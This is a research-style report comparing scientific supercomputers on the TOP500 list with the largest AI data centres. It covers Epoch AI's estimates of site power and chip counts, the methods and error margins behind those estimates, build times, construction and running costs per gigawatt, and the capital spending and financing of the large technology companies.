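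Laboratories also have a limited power supply. Livermore, in California, had to raise the capacity of its computing complex from 45 to 85 MW before it could install El Capitan. A machine of several hundred megawatts would need new transmission lines and substations as well as a new building. Google chose The Dalles because power was available there, but a laboratory can't easily move.

A laboratory would gain less from a much larger machine because it needs 64-bit arithmetic. Chip makers design their most advanced products for AI customers, who want speed in number formats with fewer bits. In *HPC In An AI World*, the computer scientist Dan Reed writes that most scientific programs still run on hardware designed for other purposes. He argues that scientific computing can't pay for its own chips because "we in HPC are poor and our market is small". Emulation could help by letting AI chips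 do accurate 64-bit calculations, but faster arithmetic does little for programs limited by memory access.

Growth has slowed as a result. HPCwire's *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (2024) reports that Erich Strohmaier, one of TOP500's organisers, said performance had been growing more slowly since 2017 and nobody should expect a ten-exaFLOP/s machine by 2030. The top speed on the TOP500 list only doubled between June 2022 and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach ten exaFLOP/s around 2035.

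### The November 2026 list

The top ten did not change between June and November 2026, and only 27 of the 500 machines were new. TOP500 (2026) calls this the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". A year earlier, 45 were new, according to The Next Platform (2025). The highest-ranked new machine, South Korea's HANGANG, entered at number 12. The combined speed of all 500 machines still rose by 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaFLOP/s, and the slowest machine on the list was 7.3% faster than the slowest in June.

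TOP500's organisers say that growth has moved to "AI factories", meaning large AI data centres, and from capability systems, which exist to solve the hardest single problems, to capacity systems, which run many smaller jobs. The Chinese news site Guancha relays this explanation in 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, and adds an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity exceeds 15 million H100-equivalents. That is about a thousand times the roughly 14,400 H100s in Eagle, which ranks seventh.

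Shilov (2026) goes further in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, writing that AI data centres are absorbing new hardware. The figures show that AI computing is far larger than scientific computing, but showing that laboratories tried to buy chips and lost them to AI companies would require evidence of delayed or cancelled orders.

Part of the drop may also come from the timing of laboratory purchases. American national laboratories replaced their largest machines at around the same time, and The Next Platform reports that the November 2024 list gained nearly three times as much new capacity as the one a year later. A quiet period after so many replacements is normal. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* ("The most boring TOP500 in history, but with a small Chinese surprise", 2026) attributes the stability to a mature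 market. Neither explanation fully accounts for a record low, but both are compatible with a shift of money towards AI.

### Why most AI clusters are missing

Entry to the list is voluntary, and most cloud and AI companies don't submit their machines. A Linpack run occupies the whole machine for hours, after days of tuning, and customers learn little from the result about the machine's value for AI. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the test as a distraction for the owners of private clusters. A place on the list also carries less prestige than it once did. In comments on Reed's essay, Lockwood writes that politicians now understand "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" or "gigawatts" without any benchmark.

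Some AI clusters, such as those built on Google's TPUs, are ineligible for the TOP500 list because their chips have no 64-bit arithmetic circuits and the list bars emulation. Other machines, including scientific ones, are absent because of secrecy. The Next Platform notes that China's national laboratories and a large American centre at the University of Illinois run clusters that they don't submit.

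Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the large cloud companies entered their systems. As a rough check, Eagle's 14,400 H100s reach 561 petaFLOP/s, so about 56,000 H100s would match LineShine if speed grew in proportion. Colossus, the AI company xAI's cluster in Memphis, had about 100,000 H100s in 2024. A study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that it was probably more powerful than El Capitan. Goodrich's claim is plausible for clusters of H100s, but newer AI chips devote less of their circuitry to 64-bit arithmetic, so a cluster many times more powerful for AI may gain much less on Linpack.

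## How large are the biggest AI data centres?

The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 1,246 MW of IT power in late November 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is about thirty times as much as LineShine, the fastest scientific supercomputer. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Only one other site has passed a gigawatt of IT power.

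| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

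All five are in the United States. The largest site outside the country in Epoch AI's mid-November listing was DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, with 473 MW. Chinese sites are further behind in computing capacity than in power. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 18% of Colossus 2's IT power in early November but only 7% of its computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

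Epoch AI's database covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be from 30% to 79%. The capacity missing from the database is more likely to be in smaller sites, because the largest ones attract news reports and are easy to see from above.

### Three of the largest sites

Colossus 2 started in a million-square-foot warehouse that xAI bought in March 2025, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*. The warehouse has about fifteen times the floor area of each building on the 2008 blueprint of The Dalles. By September 2025 it had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. xAI has since added a second building, begun a third and installed arrays of large fans that release heat into the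 outside air without evaporating water.

SpaceX's filings for its initial public offering list about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors in a first cluster, 110,000 of the newer GB300 in a second, and at least 220,000 more GB300s in the next expansion. Epoch AI believes all 440,000 were in place by June 2026.

Amazon's New Carlisle data centre has many more buildings. Amazon is building it on 1,200 acres (4.9 km²) of former farmland, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists 18 buildings in operation and projects another 14 in 2028. The first 16 have about 57 MW each.

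The first seven buildings hold nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, so the first 16 would hold about 1.1 million at the same density. Each Trainium2 is about a quarter as fast as a chip at Colossus 2. Amazon cools the buildings directly with air and has no large cooling plant outside.

The Abilene data centre has eight buildings of 103 MW each, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Each building holds about 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, which would fill 700 racks of 72. A rack takes up about half a square metre of floor, so one building's racks would fit on a basketball court if they stood side by side. Aisles, network cabinets, and electrical and cooling equipment need far more space than the racks. Rows of air-cooled chillers, each with 24 fans, stand outside.

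OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW of facility power but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Microsoft is now developing a 900 MW site next door with the same construction company, Crusoe. Epoch AI lists the two sites separately, but together they would have about 2.1 GW when complete, so the ranking depends partly on whether adjacent sites are counted as one.

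### How long construction takes

Colossus 2 went from land clearing to a working cluster in under eight months, while New Carlisle and Abilene each took about 16 months. xAI saved time by using an existing warehouse and installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. xAI built its first Colossus cluster, also in Memphis, in 122 days, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025).

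Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt of facility power about 15 months after land clearing, compared with about 25 months for New Carlisle and 29 for Abilene. These figures are based on Epoch AI's dates and its usual assumptions about PUE.

Build times depend on the starting point chosen. DataCenterNews reports that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI saw land clearing in February 2024 and dates the operation of those seven buildings to June 2025, about 16 months later.

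Companies also use different definitions of when a site becomes operational. According to Epoch AI, some give the date when it first draws power and others the date when its computers start work. DataCenterNews describes the New Carlisle campus as fully operational in October 2025, but by Epoch AI's count only the first seven buildings were running then.

### How outsiders estimate a site's power

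Epoch AI combines satellite images, permits and chip counts. The cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, then count the units and their fans. Epoch AI has used the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to work out how cooling capacity depends on the number and size of the fans. The estimate is then:

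IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computing hardware, such as power supplies and lighting. An image of a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

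Permits can also help where the cooling equipment is hidden. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the size of each. Operators often install enough to run the whole site, so the generators' combined capacity is a rough guide to the site's capacity. This works less well at the largest AI sites, which increasingly have much less backup than their full load. Permits also describe plans, which may change.

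The most reliable method starts with the number of chips:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

SpaceX's filing lists about 210, 220 and 400 MW for the three groups of chips at Colossus 2, or 830 MW in total. Epoch AI takes this to be the power of the AI servers alone and multiplies it by 1.14 to include other IT equipment, which gives 946 MW. As a check, it estimated that the cooling equipment on site in June could support about 850 MW of IT power and that the electricity supply could support about 900 MW.

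Chip counts can be ambiguous too. Nvidia's GB200 is a module with two B200 GPUs, but companies often call a single GPU a GB200, so a report of 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. Power figures help show which is meant. At Colossus 2, 210 MW shared among 110,000 processors is 1.9 kW each, which is about right for one GPU and its share of a server but too little for two GPUs.

Few outsiders can repeat the whole process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. SemiAnalysis, a research firm with a similar model, sells its results to companies.

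### How large the errors are

According to Epoch AI, an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That gives a range of 890 to 1,744 MW for Colossus 2 and 741 to 1,452 MW for New Carlisle. The ranges overlap so much that it is uncertain which site is larger. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 70% chance that Colossus 2 is larger.

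Colossus 2 overtook New Carlisle in Epoch AI's ranking during November. On 6 November, Epoch AI estimated New Carlisle at 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 at 946 MW. By the end of the month, it had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, although it had not expected the next expansion until February 2027. SpaceXAI may have installed equipment early, or Epoch AI may have found that its earlier figure was too low. The difference between the two estimates for Colossus 2 is within the normal margin of error.

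A building's start date is often harder to determine than its power capacity. On 17 April 2026 Epoch AI reported that four buildings at Abilene were running, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW of IT power was operating, and Epoch AI halved its estimate, according to its *Changelog*. The buildings had looked complete from above, but not all the computers inside were in use.

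The current figures for New Carlisle and Abilene also include buildings that nobody has publicly confirmed to be running. Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image of New Carlisle dates from June, when generators and cooling equipment around two buildings were still unfinished. Epoch AI counts both buildings as operational from 19 October because it expects the work to have finished around then. Without these two buildings, the site would have 910 MW. Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW at Abilene. Epoch AI added the last two in November, based on how long an earlier building took.

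Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook the air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. Its model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, so Epoch AI looked for the mistake.

At Meta's Prometheus, it was hard to tell which buildings contained AI chips. In April, after advice from someone familiar with the project, Epoch AI removed six buildings and cut the site's projected capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. Its figures for the site have kept changing. In June, Epoch AI put Prometheus at about 760,000 H100-equivalents. In mid-November, the site was absent from a top five whose smallest site had 637,000, but by the end of the month it was listed at 770,000.

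Estimates of computing capacity have an extra source of error because they depend on the type of chip as well as the power. On 6 November, Epoch AI changed its view of which chips were in Huawei's site at Wuhu in eastern China. This cut its estimate of the site's computing capacity by 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, but hardly changed its estimate of the power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

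Company statements can be less accurate than satellite estimates. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI published an image suggesting it had only 350 MW of cooling. SpaceX's own filing supports the lower figure, since its first two clusters used about 430 MW together and, by Epoch AI's dating, the second didn't start until April.

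### How fast the record has grown

The record for IT power at a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to an analysis Epoch AI published in September 2026. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, held the record in August 2024 with 237 MW. The first Colossus overtook it in February 2025 with 278 MW, followed by New Carlisle in June with 398 MW. New Carlisle grew to 626 MW in December and 910 MW in March 2026. The record then passed to Colossus 2 in June (946 MW), back to New Carlisle in October (1,037 MW) and to Colossus 2 again in November (1,246 MW).

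Growth from 237 to 1,246 MW in just under 28 months means doubling every eleven and a half months. This is slightly slower than the trend Epoch AI fitted to all the records up to June, but the difference means little with so few data points and errors of up to 40% in many of them.

The record for computing capacity has doubled about every seven months, faster than the power record. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at Papillion in August 2024 to 1,475,000 at Colossus 2, about 18 times as many, while the power record grew about fivefold. The rest of the increase came from chips that do more computing per watt. This improvement looks larger than it was elsewhere because the comparison starts with Papillion, whose Google chips had less than half the computing capacity per megawatt of the H100s in the first Colossus.

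### Did five sites pass a gigawatt in 2026?

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five sites would probably pass 1 GW during 2026, and gave a month for each. The forecast was for facility power, so the table converts current IT power to facility power using Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.2 for the Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites and 1.4 for the other two.

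| Site | Forecast month | Month it passed 1 GW | IT power, late November (MW) | Facility power, late November (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | March | 1,037 | 1,244 |
| Colossus 2 | February | June | 1,246 | 1,744 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March (borderline) | not yet | 636 | 763 |
| Prometheus | May | not yet | 676 | 811 |
| Stargate Abilene | July | November | 824 | 1,154 |

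By these estimates, three of the five sites passed 1 GW, two to four months later than forecast. Fairwater Atlanta (called Fayetteville in the forecast) and Prometheus fell short, and would still be below 1 GW with a PUE of 1.4. Part of the shortfall at Prometheus may be due to the change in which buildings Epoch AI counts.

The result is less certain than it appears in the table, because both the forecast and the outcome rely on Epoch AI's estimates. Under the same error assumptions as before, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that Prometheus has in fact passed 1 GW, and a similar chance that New Carlisle hasn't.

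Epoch AI's forecast of computing capacity was more accurate. It expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That figure is within about 5% of Epoch AI's latest estimate.

### The next record holders

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will be the largest of the projects now under construction if it reaches the 2,263 MW of IT power that Epoch AI projects for the second quarter of 2028. At a PUE of 1.2, it would need about 2.7 GW of facility power. Epoch AI expects three other sites to reach the following levels in 2028: New Carlisle 1,925 MW, OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico 1,750 MW, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana 1,632 MW. It expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW in 2027. The largest campuses will soon cover a fifth of the area of Manhattan, according to Epoch AI (2025). That is more than twice the area of New Carlisle.

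These plans imply slower growth than in the past two years. If the record kept doubling every ten months from 1,246 MW, it would reach about 4,200 MW by May 2028, nearly twice the projection for Fairwater. But Epoch AI includes only projects that have started construction. Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt about 15 months after land clearing, so a site not yet under construction could still become the largest by May 2028. Existing projects can also fall behind schedule. A year ago, for example, Epoch AI expected Fairwater to be complete by September 2027.

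SpaceX plans to increase the power supply at Colossus 2 and to develop a much larger site. On 29 November, Musk wrote that a new connection to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, would give Colossus 2 almost 1 GW more power. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reported that TVA had given no figure and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. Two days after Musk's statement, The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the site was connected. Some of the new supply may replace the gas turbines, so the computers won't necessarily use a gigawatt more.

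The larger site, in Cochise County, Arizona, is still a proposal. Musk named it Colossus 3 on 27 November, and SpaceX has requested up to 6 GW for it, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). The county planned to vote on the project on 9 December, but Arizona's attorney general had asked it to wait.

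## What does a large data centre cost, and what does greater size save?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a data centre with 1 GW of IT power costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run. At that rate, the 1,246 MW at Colossus 2 would have cost about $47 billion. Most of the money goes on computing hardware.

### What a gigawatt costs to build

In November 2025, Epoch AI put the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware. The other $14 billion pays for land, construction labour, the building, and its electrical and cooling equipment. Server power excludes the power used by cooling and by any network or storage equipment outside the servers. All IT equipment together draws about 1.14 times as much power as the servers, so the estimate is equivalent to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, close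 to the 2026 figure. It is equivalent to about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Prices per gigawatt for the same site can therefore differ by almost half, depending on which measure of power is used.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, divides its spending in much the same way. Servers and network equipment took about 65% of its infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026, and data centres the other 35%, according to a company statement quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Bank of America's estimate for IT equipment is higher, at 80%, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

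*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives the investment firm Bernstein's breakdown of the rest. Generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total cost, transformers 5%, uninterruptible power supplies 4% and cooling 4%. The power equipment therefore costs nearly four times as much as the cooling equipment.

### Google's figures from 2007

According to *More Power to Google* (2007), the Google engineer Luiz Barroso said in an April 2007 talk that a data centre cost $10 to $22 per watt to build and that electricity cost 80 cents per watt. The building cost equals $10–22 billion per gigawatt, at most half of Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion.

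The two figures cover different things, however. *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer* (Fan, Weber and Barroso, 2007) gives a range of $10 to $20 per watt available to computing equipment, for the facility without its servers. This is a typical industry cost, and Google may have paid more or less. The matching modern figure is Epoch AI's $14 billion for everything except hardware, or about $12 per watt of IT power. The facility's cost per watt has therefore hardly changed in almost twenty years. After inflation it has fallen, since American consumer prices have risen by more than half.

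The 80 cents is the price of one watt of electricity for a year. A watt uses 8.76 kWh in that time, so the price was about 9.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. It doesn't include cooling. Fan and colleagues added 50% for cooling and conversion losses and assumed an average load of 85%:

$0.80 × 1.5 × 0.85 = $1.02 per watt of computing capacity per year

Ten years of electricity would then cost $10.20 per watt, slightly less than the $11 they assumed for the building. This is the basis of Barroso's remark that building a data centre costs more than powering it for ten years.

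The hardware has become much more expensive per watt. In *Where Does the Power Go & What to do About it?* (2009), James Hamilton, an Amazon engineer, priced a 15 MW facility at $200 million and the 50,000 servers inside at $2,000 each, or $100 million in total. That is $13 per watt for the facility and half as much, $7 per watt, for the servers. Epoch AI's figures for an AI site work out at $12 per watt for the facility and about twice as much, $26 per watt, for the hardware.

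### What a gigawatt costs each year

To compare a building with an electricity bill, analysts turn the capital cost into yearly payments, much like those on a loan. The payments depend on how long the equipment lasts and on the return that investors require. Epoch AI uses yearly payments of 24% of the purchase price for servers and networks and 13% for facilities. Applied to the 2025 capital costs, converted to IT power, this gives:

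- **Computing hardware:** $26.3 billion × 0.24 = $6.3 billion
- **Facility:** $12.3 billion × 0.13 = $1.6 billion
- **Running costs:** $0.9 billion

The total is $8.8 billion a year. Epoch AI's own total, from newer prices, is $8.5 billion. Running costs include maintenance, staff, taxes and water, but electricity is the largest item. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and an average load of 71%:

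1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = $591 million

Electricity is therefore about 7% of the yearly cost. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Electricity ($ million a year) | Total ($ billion a year) | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 591 | 8.5 | 7% |
| Price 4.2 cents (industrial and commercial average at The Dalles, 2007) | 298 | 8.2 | 4% |
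| Price doubled to 16.7 cents | 1,183 | 9.1 | 13% |
| PUE 1.52 (industry average) | 788 | 8.7 | 9% |
| Full load all year | 833 | 8.7 | 10% |
| Hardware lasts 3 years | 591 | 13 | 5% |
| Hardware lasts 7 years | 591 | 7 | 8% |

Electricity makes up about a quarter of the total cost only if its price doubles, PUE is 1.52, the machines run at full load all year and the hardware lasts seven years. The life of the hardware affects the total far more than electricity does, because replacing it after three years instead of seven adds $6 billion a year, ten times the electricity bill.

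Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, gives a higher estimate for electricity costs. It estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware, the generation after Blackwell, would cost up to $47 billion to build and $1.3 billion a year to power, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Even at full load all year, that power cost implies a price of 13 to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

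Electricity used to make up a larger share of the cost. In Hamilton's 2009 example it was 19% of the monthly cost, at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.7. NANOG's *Data Center Challenges* reproduces another breakdown from that year, with electricity at 15% and servers at 45%. Both were for ordinary cloud servers, which cost much less per watt than AI hardware.

### What greater size saves

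Large internet companies pay far less per unit than small ones. Hamilton used 2006 data to compare a very large service with one of about 1,000 servers. The large service paid a seventh as much per unit of network traffic and less than a fifth as much per unit of storage. Each of its administrators looked after more than 1,000 servers, compared with about 140 at an ordinary company.

But these savings depend mainly on the size of the company rather than the size of each site. A company with ten 100 MW sites can negotiate the same discounts and reuse the same building design as one with a single 1 GW site. There is also little left to save on staff. In *Cost of Power in Large-Scale Data Centers* (2008), Hamilton mentions large sites where security and hardware maintenance took less than one person per megawatt.

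A larger site can use some equipment, such as a substation, more cheaply. But Bernstein estimates that transformers make up 5% of the capital cost. If that is right, even halving their price would cut the capital cost by only 2.5%.

Epoch AI's estimate of yearly cost fell from $10.8 million per megawatt in its earlier model of a 100 MW site to $8.5 million in its model of a 1 GW site. Epoch AI also switched to newer servers and updated other prices, so the 21% drop doesn't measure the benefit of size.

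**Cheaper power.** A discount of one cent per kilowatt-hour saves a 1 GW site about $71 million a year, or 0.8% of its yearly cost. *Diseconomies of Scale* (Church and Hamilton, 2008) assumed that a large data centre paid 3 cents per kilowatt-hour when households paid 9. That 6-cent discount would save the site $425 million a year, or 5%.

Church and Hamilton also pointed out a hidden cost of large data centres, which take high-voltage power and have to buy their own transformers. A household gets electricity at a voltage it can use, and the utility pays for the transformers and the losses along the way. They estimated that distribution equipment without any backup was 10–20% of the cost of a data centre, and that 10–12% of the electricity was lost on the way to the servers.

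**Better cooling.** Lowering PUE from the industry average of 1.52 to 1.14 would save a 1 GW site about $197 million a year, or 2%. However, hyperscale companies also achieve a low PUE at much smaller sites, and their sites in Guidi and colleagues' American sample average only 40 MW.

Some computations need constant communication between servers, and they slow down when the servers are far apart. A signal in optical fibre takes about five microseconds per kilometre, or five milliseconds over 1,000 kilometres. Long-distance links also cost far more than links within a building, according to *The Cost of a Cloud* (Greenberg, Hamilton and colleagues, 2009). These delays and costs are a good reason to put a single large training run on one site, but a weak reason to concentrate inference.

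Even with these generous assumptions, cheaper power, better cooling and cheaper transformers would together save less than a tenth of the yearly cost. The need for fast links is a stronger argument for gigawatt sites, but only for companies that train very large models.

### The case against very large sites

A failure at a large site can stop a lot of work at once, so operators spend heavily to prevent one. Hamilton estimated in 2009 that backup power accounted for more than 20% of a data centre's cost. He suggested building a larger number of smaller, cheaper sites and using software to move work elsewhere when one failed.

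Church and Hamilton compared a 13.5 MW data centre with 1,125 ordinary flats, each holding 48 servers. The flats would cost $112.5 million, while the data centre would cost over $200 million. Electricity would cost $10.6 million a year for the flats and $3.5 million for the data centre, but renting out the rest of each flat would bring in $8.1 million a year.

The comparison favours the flats because it omits backup power and the extra software needed to survive failures. The yearly saving also disappears without the rent. Church and Hamilton were arguing that large data centres must be wasting money if such a crazy idea came close to competing, not proposing that anyone build it.

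Their solution suits web services better than training. A search engine can send requests to another site, but a training run can't easily move its work when a large part of its hardware loses power. But it can save its progress regularly and restart later, which may help explain why the largest AI sites don't have enough backup power to run at full load.

Concentrating capacity at one site also increases the possible loss from an attack. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after fighting with Iran began in 2026, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. In their model of a long war, insurance costs 1% of capital cost each year. For a $38 billion site, that would be $380 million a year, about two-thirds of the electricity bill.

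The local power supply sets another limit. Ten 100 MW sites can use spare capacity in ten places, while a 1 GW site may have to wait for new power lines or build its own power plant. A long wait can cost more than the site's size saves.

Demand may also fall short. If customers wanted only half of a 1 GW site's computing, halving its electricity use would save about $0.3 billion of its $8.5 billion annual cost, so each unit of computing would cost almost twice as much. Church and Hamilton noted that an owner could buy or sell flats as demand changed, whereas a data centre was a 15-year commitment.

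Today more of this risk comes from the hardware than from the building. Most of the money is spent on hardware, which has only a few years to earn back its cost, whether it is on one site or ten. In its accounts, Alphabet gives its servers a useful life of about six years and its data centres seven to 40.

### Why early power now matters more than cheap power

Cheap electricity drew Google to The Dalles and Microsoft to Quincy in 2006. Electricity makes up 19% of the total cost in Hamilton's example, so halving its price would cut the total by more than 9%. In Epoch AI's model, electricity's share is 7%, and the saving would be about 3.5%.

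The income a site can earn has become very large. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100 MW AI data centre in the United States over 12 years and estimated that it would be worth about $10 billion to its owner. They also calculated how much various problems would reduce that value.

| Change | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
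| No state tax incentives | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan | 172 |
| Gas turbines cost twice as much | 168 |

The loss in this model rises in proportion to the electricity price, so free electricity would add about $441 million, which wouldn't make up for a one-year delay. Paying double for gas turbines would be worthwhile if it got the site running three months earlier.

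The difference arises because the site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, while its electricity would cost about $5 million a month on Epoch AI's assumptions. The revenue figure depends on strong demand, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a price of $10 an hour for each GB200 processor. If that hourly price were lower, a delay would cost less and the cost of electricity would matter more.

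A data centre landlord has different priorities. McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* attributes differences in cost between countries mainly to electricity prices and cooling. It excludes the chips, which tenants supply, so electricity makes up a much larger share of the remaining cost.

### How much the large companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's count from their results. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

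| Company | Third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | Forecast for 2026, made in January ($ billion) | Forecast for 2026, made in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 45 (the remainder) | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |

The four spent roughly $400 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion for 2024, and Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) reports average growth of 60% in 2025. Including the software company Oracle, the total that year was about $440 billion, judging by the growth rate in IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025).

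IEEE ComSoc estimated that about three-quarters of the five companies' spending in 2026 would go on AI infrastructure. Amazon also invests in warehouses and delivery, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter.

Other projects don't appear in full. Meta owns only 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, so about $33 billion of the construction money comes from other investors. Meta will lease the finished sites.

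Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI.

### How they pay for it

Until recently these companies could pay for new data centres from the cash their businesses produced. But from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capital spending at the four companies and Oracle grew by about 70% a year while their operating cash flow grew by 23%, according to Epoch AI's analysis of their filings. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

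Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending, was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in that quarter. On Epoch AI's trends, Alphabet's would not have turned negative until early 2027, and Meta's until later that year. One quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change, and Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall was partly due to a European fine and inventory for sales of its TPU systems. Over the previous 12 months, the four companies together still had free cash flow of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

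The four companies and Oracle had raised $255 billion from shares and bonds by June 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Alphabet alone raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. FactSet (2026) also lists large leasing deals among the new sources of funding.

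Future commitments are larger still. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of purchases and had another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. These commitments cover several years and include energy and inventory as well as computing equipment.

All five companies remain profitable, partly because they pay for a server when they buy it but deduct the cost from profit gradually over the server's life. Much of the cost of 2026's purchases will therefore reduce profits in later years.

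### Will revenue cover the cost?

Sceptics of the spending compare it with AI revenue. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia calculated that the industry needed $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its infrastructure, according to Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*. Dubach put actual revenue at $50–100 billion in early 2026 and says that direct AI revenue covers only about 15% of AI capital spending.

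The 15% exaggerates the gap, because hardware bought in one year can earn money for several. The yearly cost model gives a fairer comparison. If three-quarters of the four companies' planned $730 billion goes on AI, it will buy about 14 GW of data centres at $38 billion per gigawatt. At a yearly cost of $8.5 billion per gigawatt, those sites must bring in about $120 billion a year to pay for themselves and give investors a normal return. This is a minimum, because it excludes the cost of developing AI models and selling services, as well as the revenue needed to cover the costs of data centres from earlier years.

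Sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose by 48% in a year to $33.2 billion in the third quarter, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) ("Tech giants will spend $750 billion on AI despite slowdown in core business"). That increase is worth about $43 billion a year. By the same cost model, Microsoft's $170 billion of investment in 2026 would cost about $38 billion a year. If Azure's sales keep growing this fast, they could cover the cost of the new sites, although they also have to pay for staff, software and older equipment.

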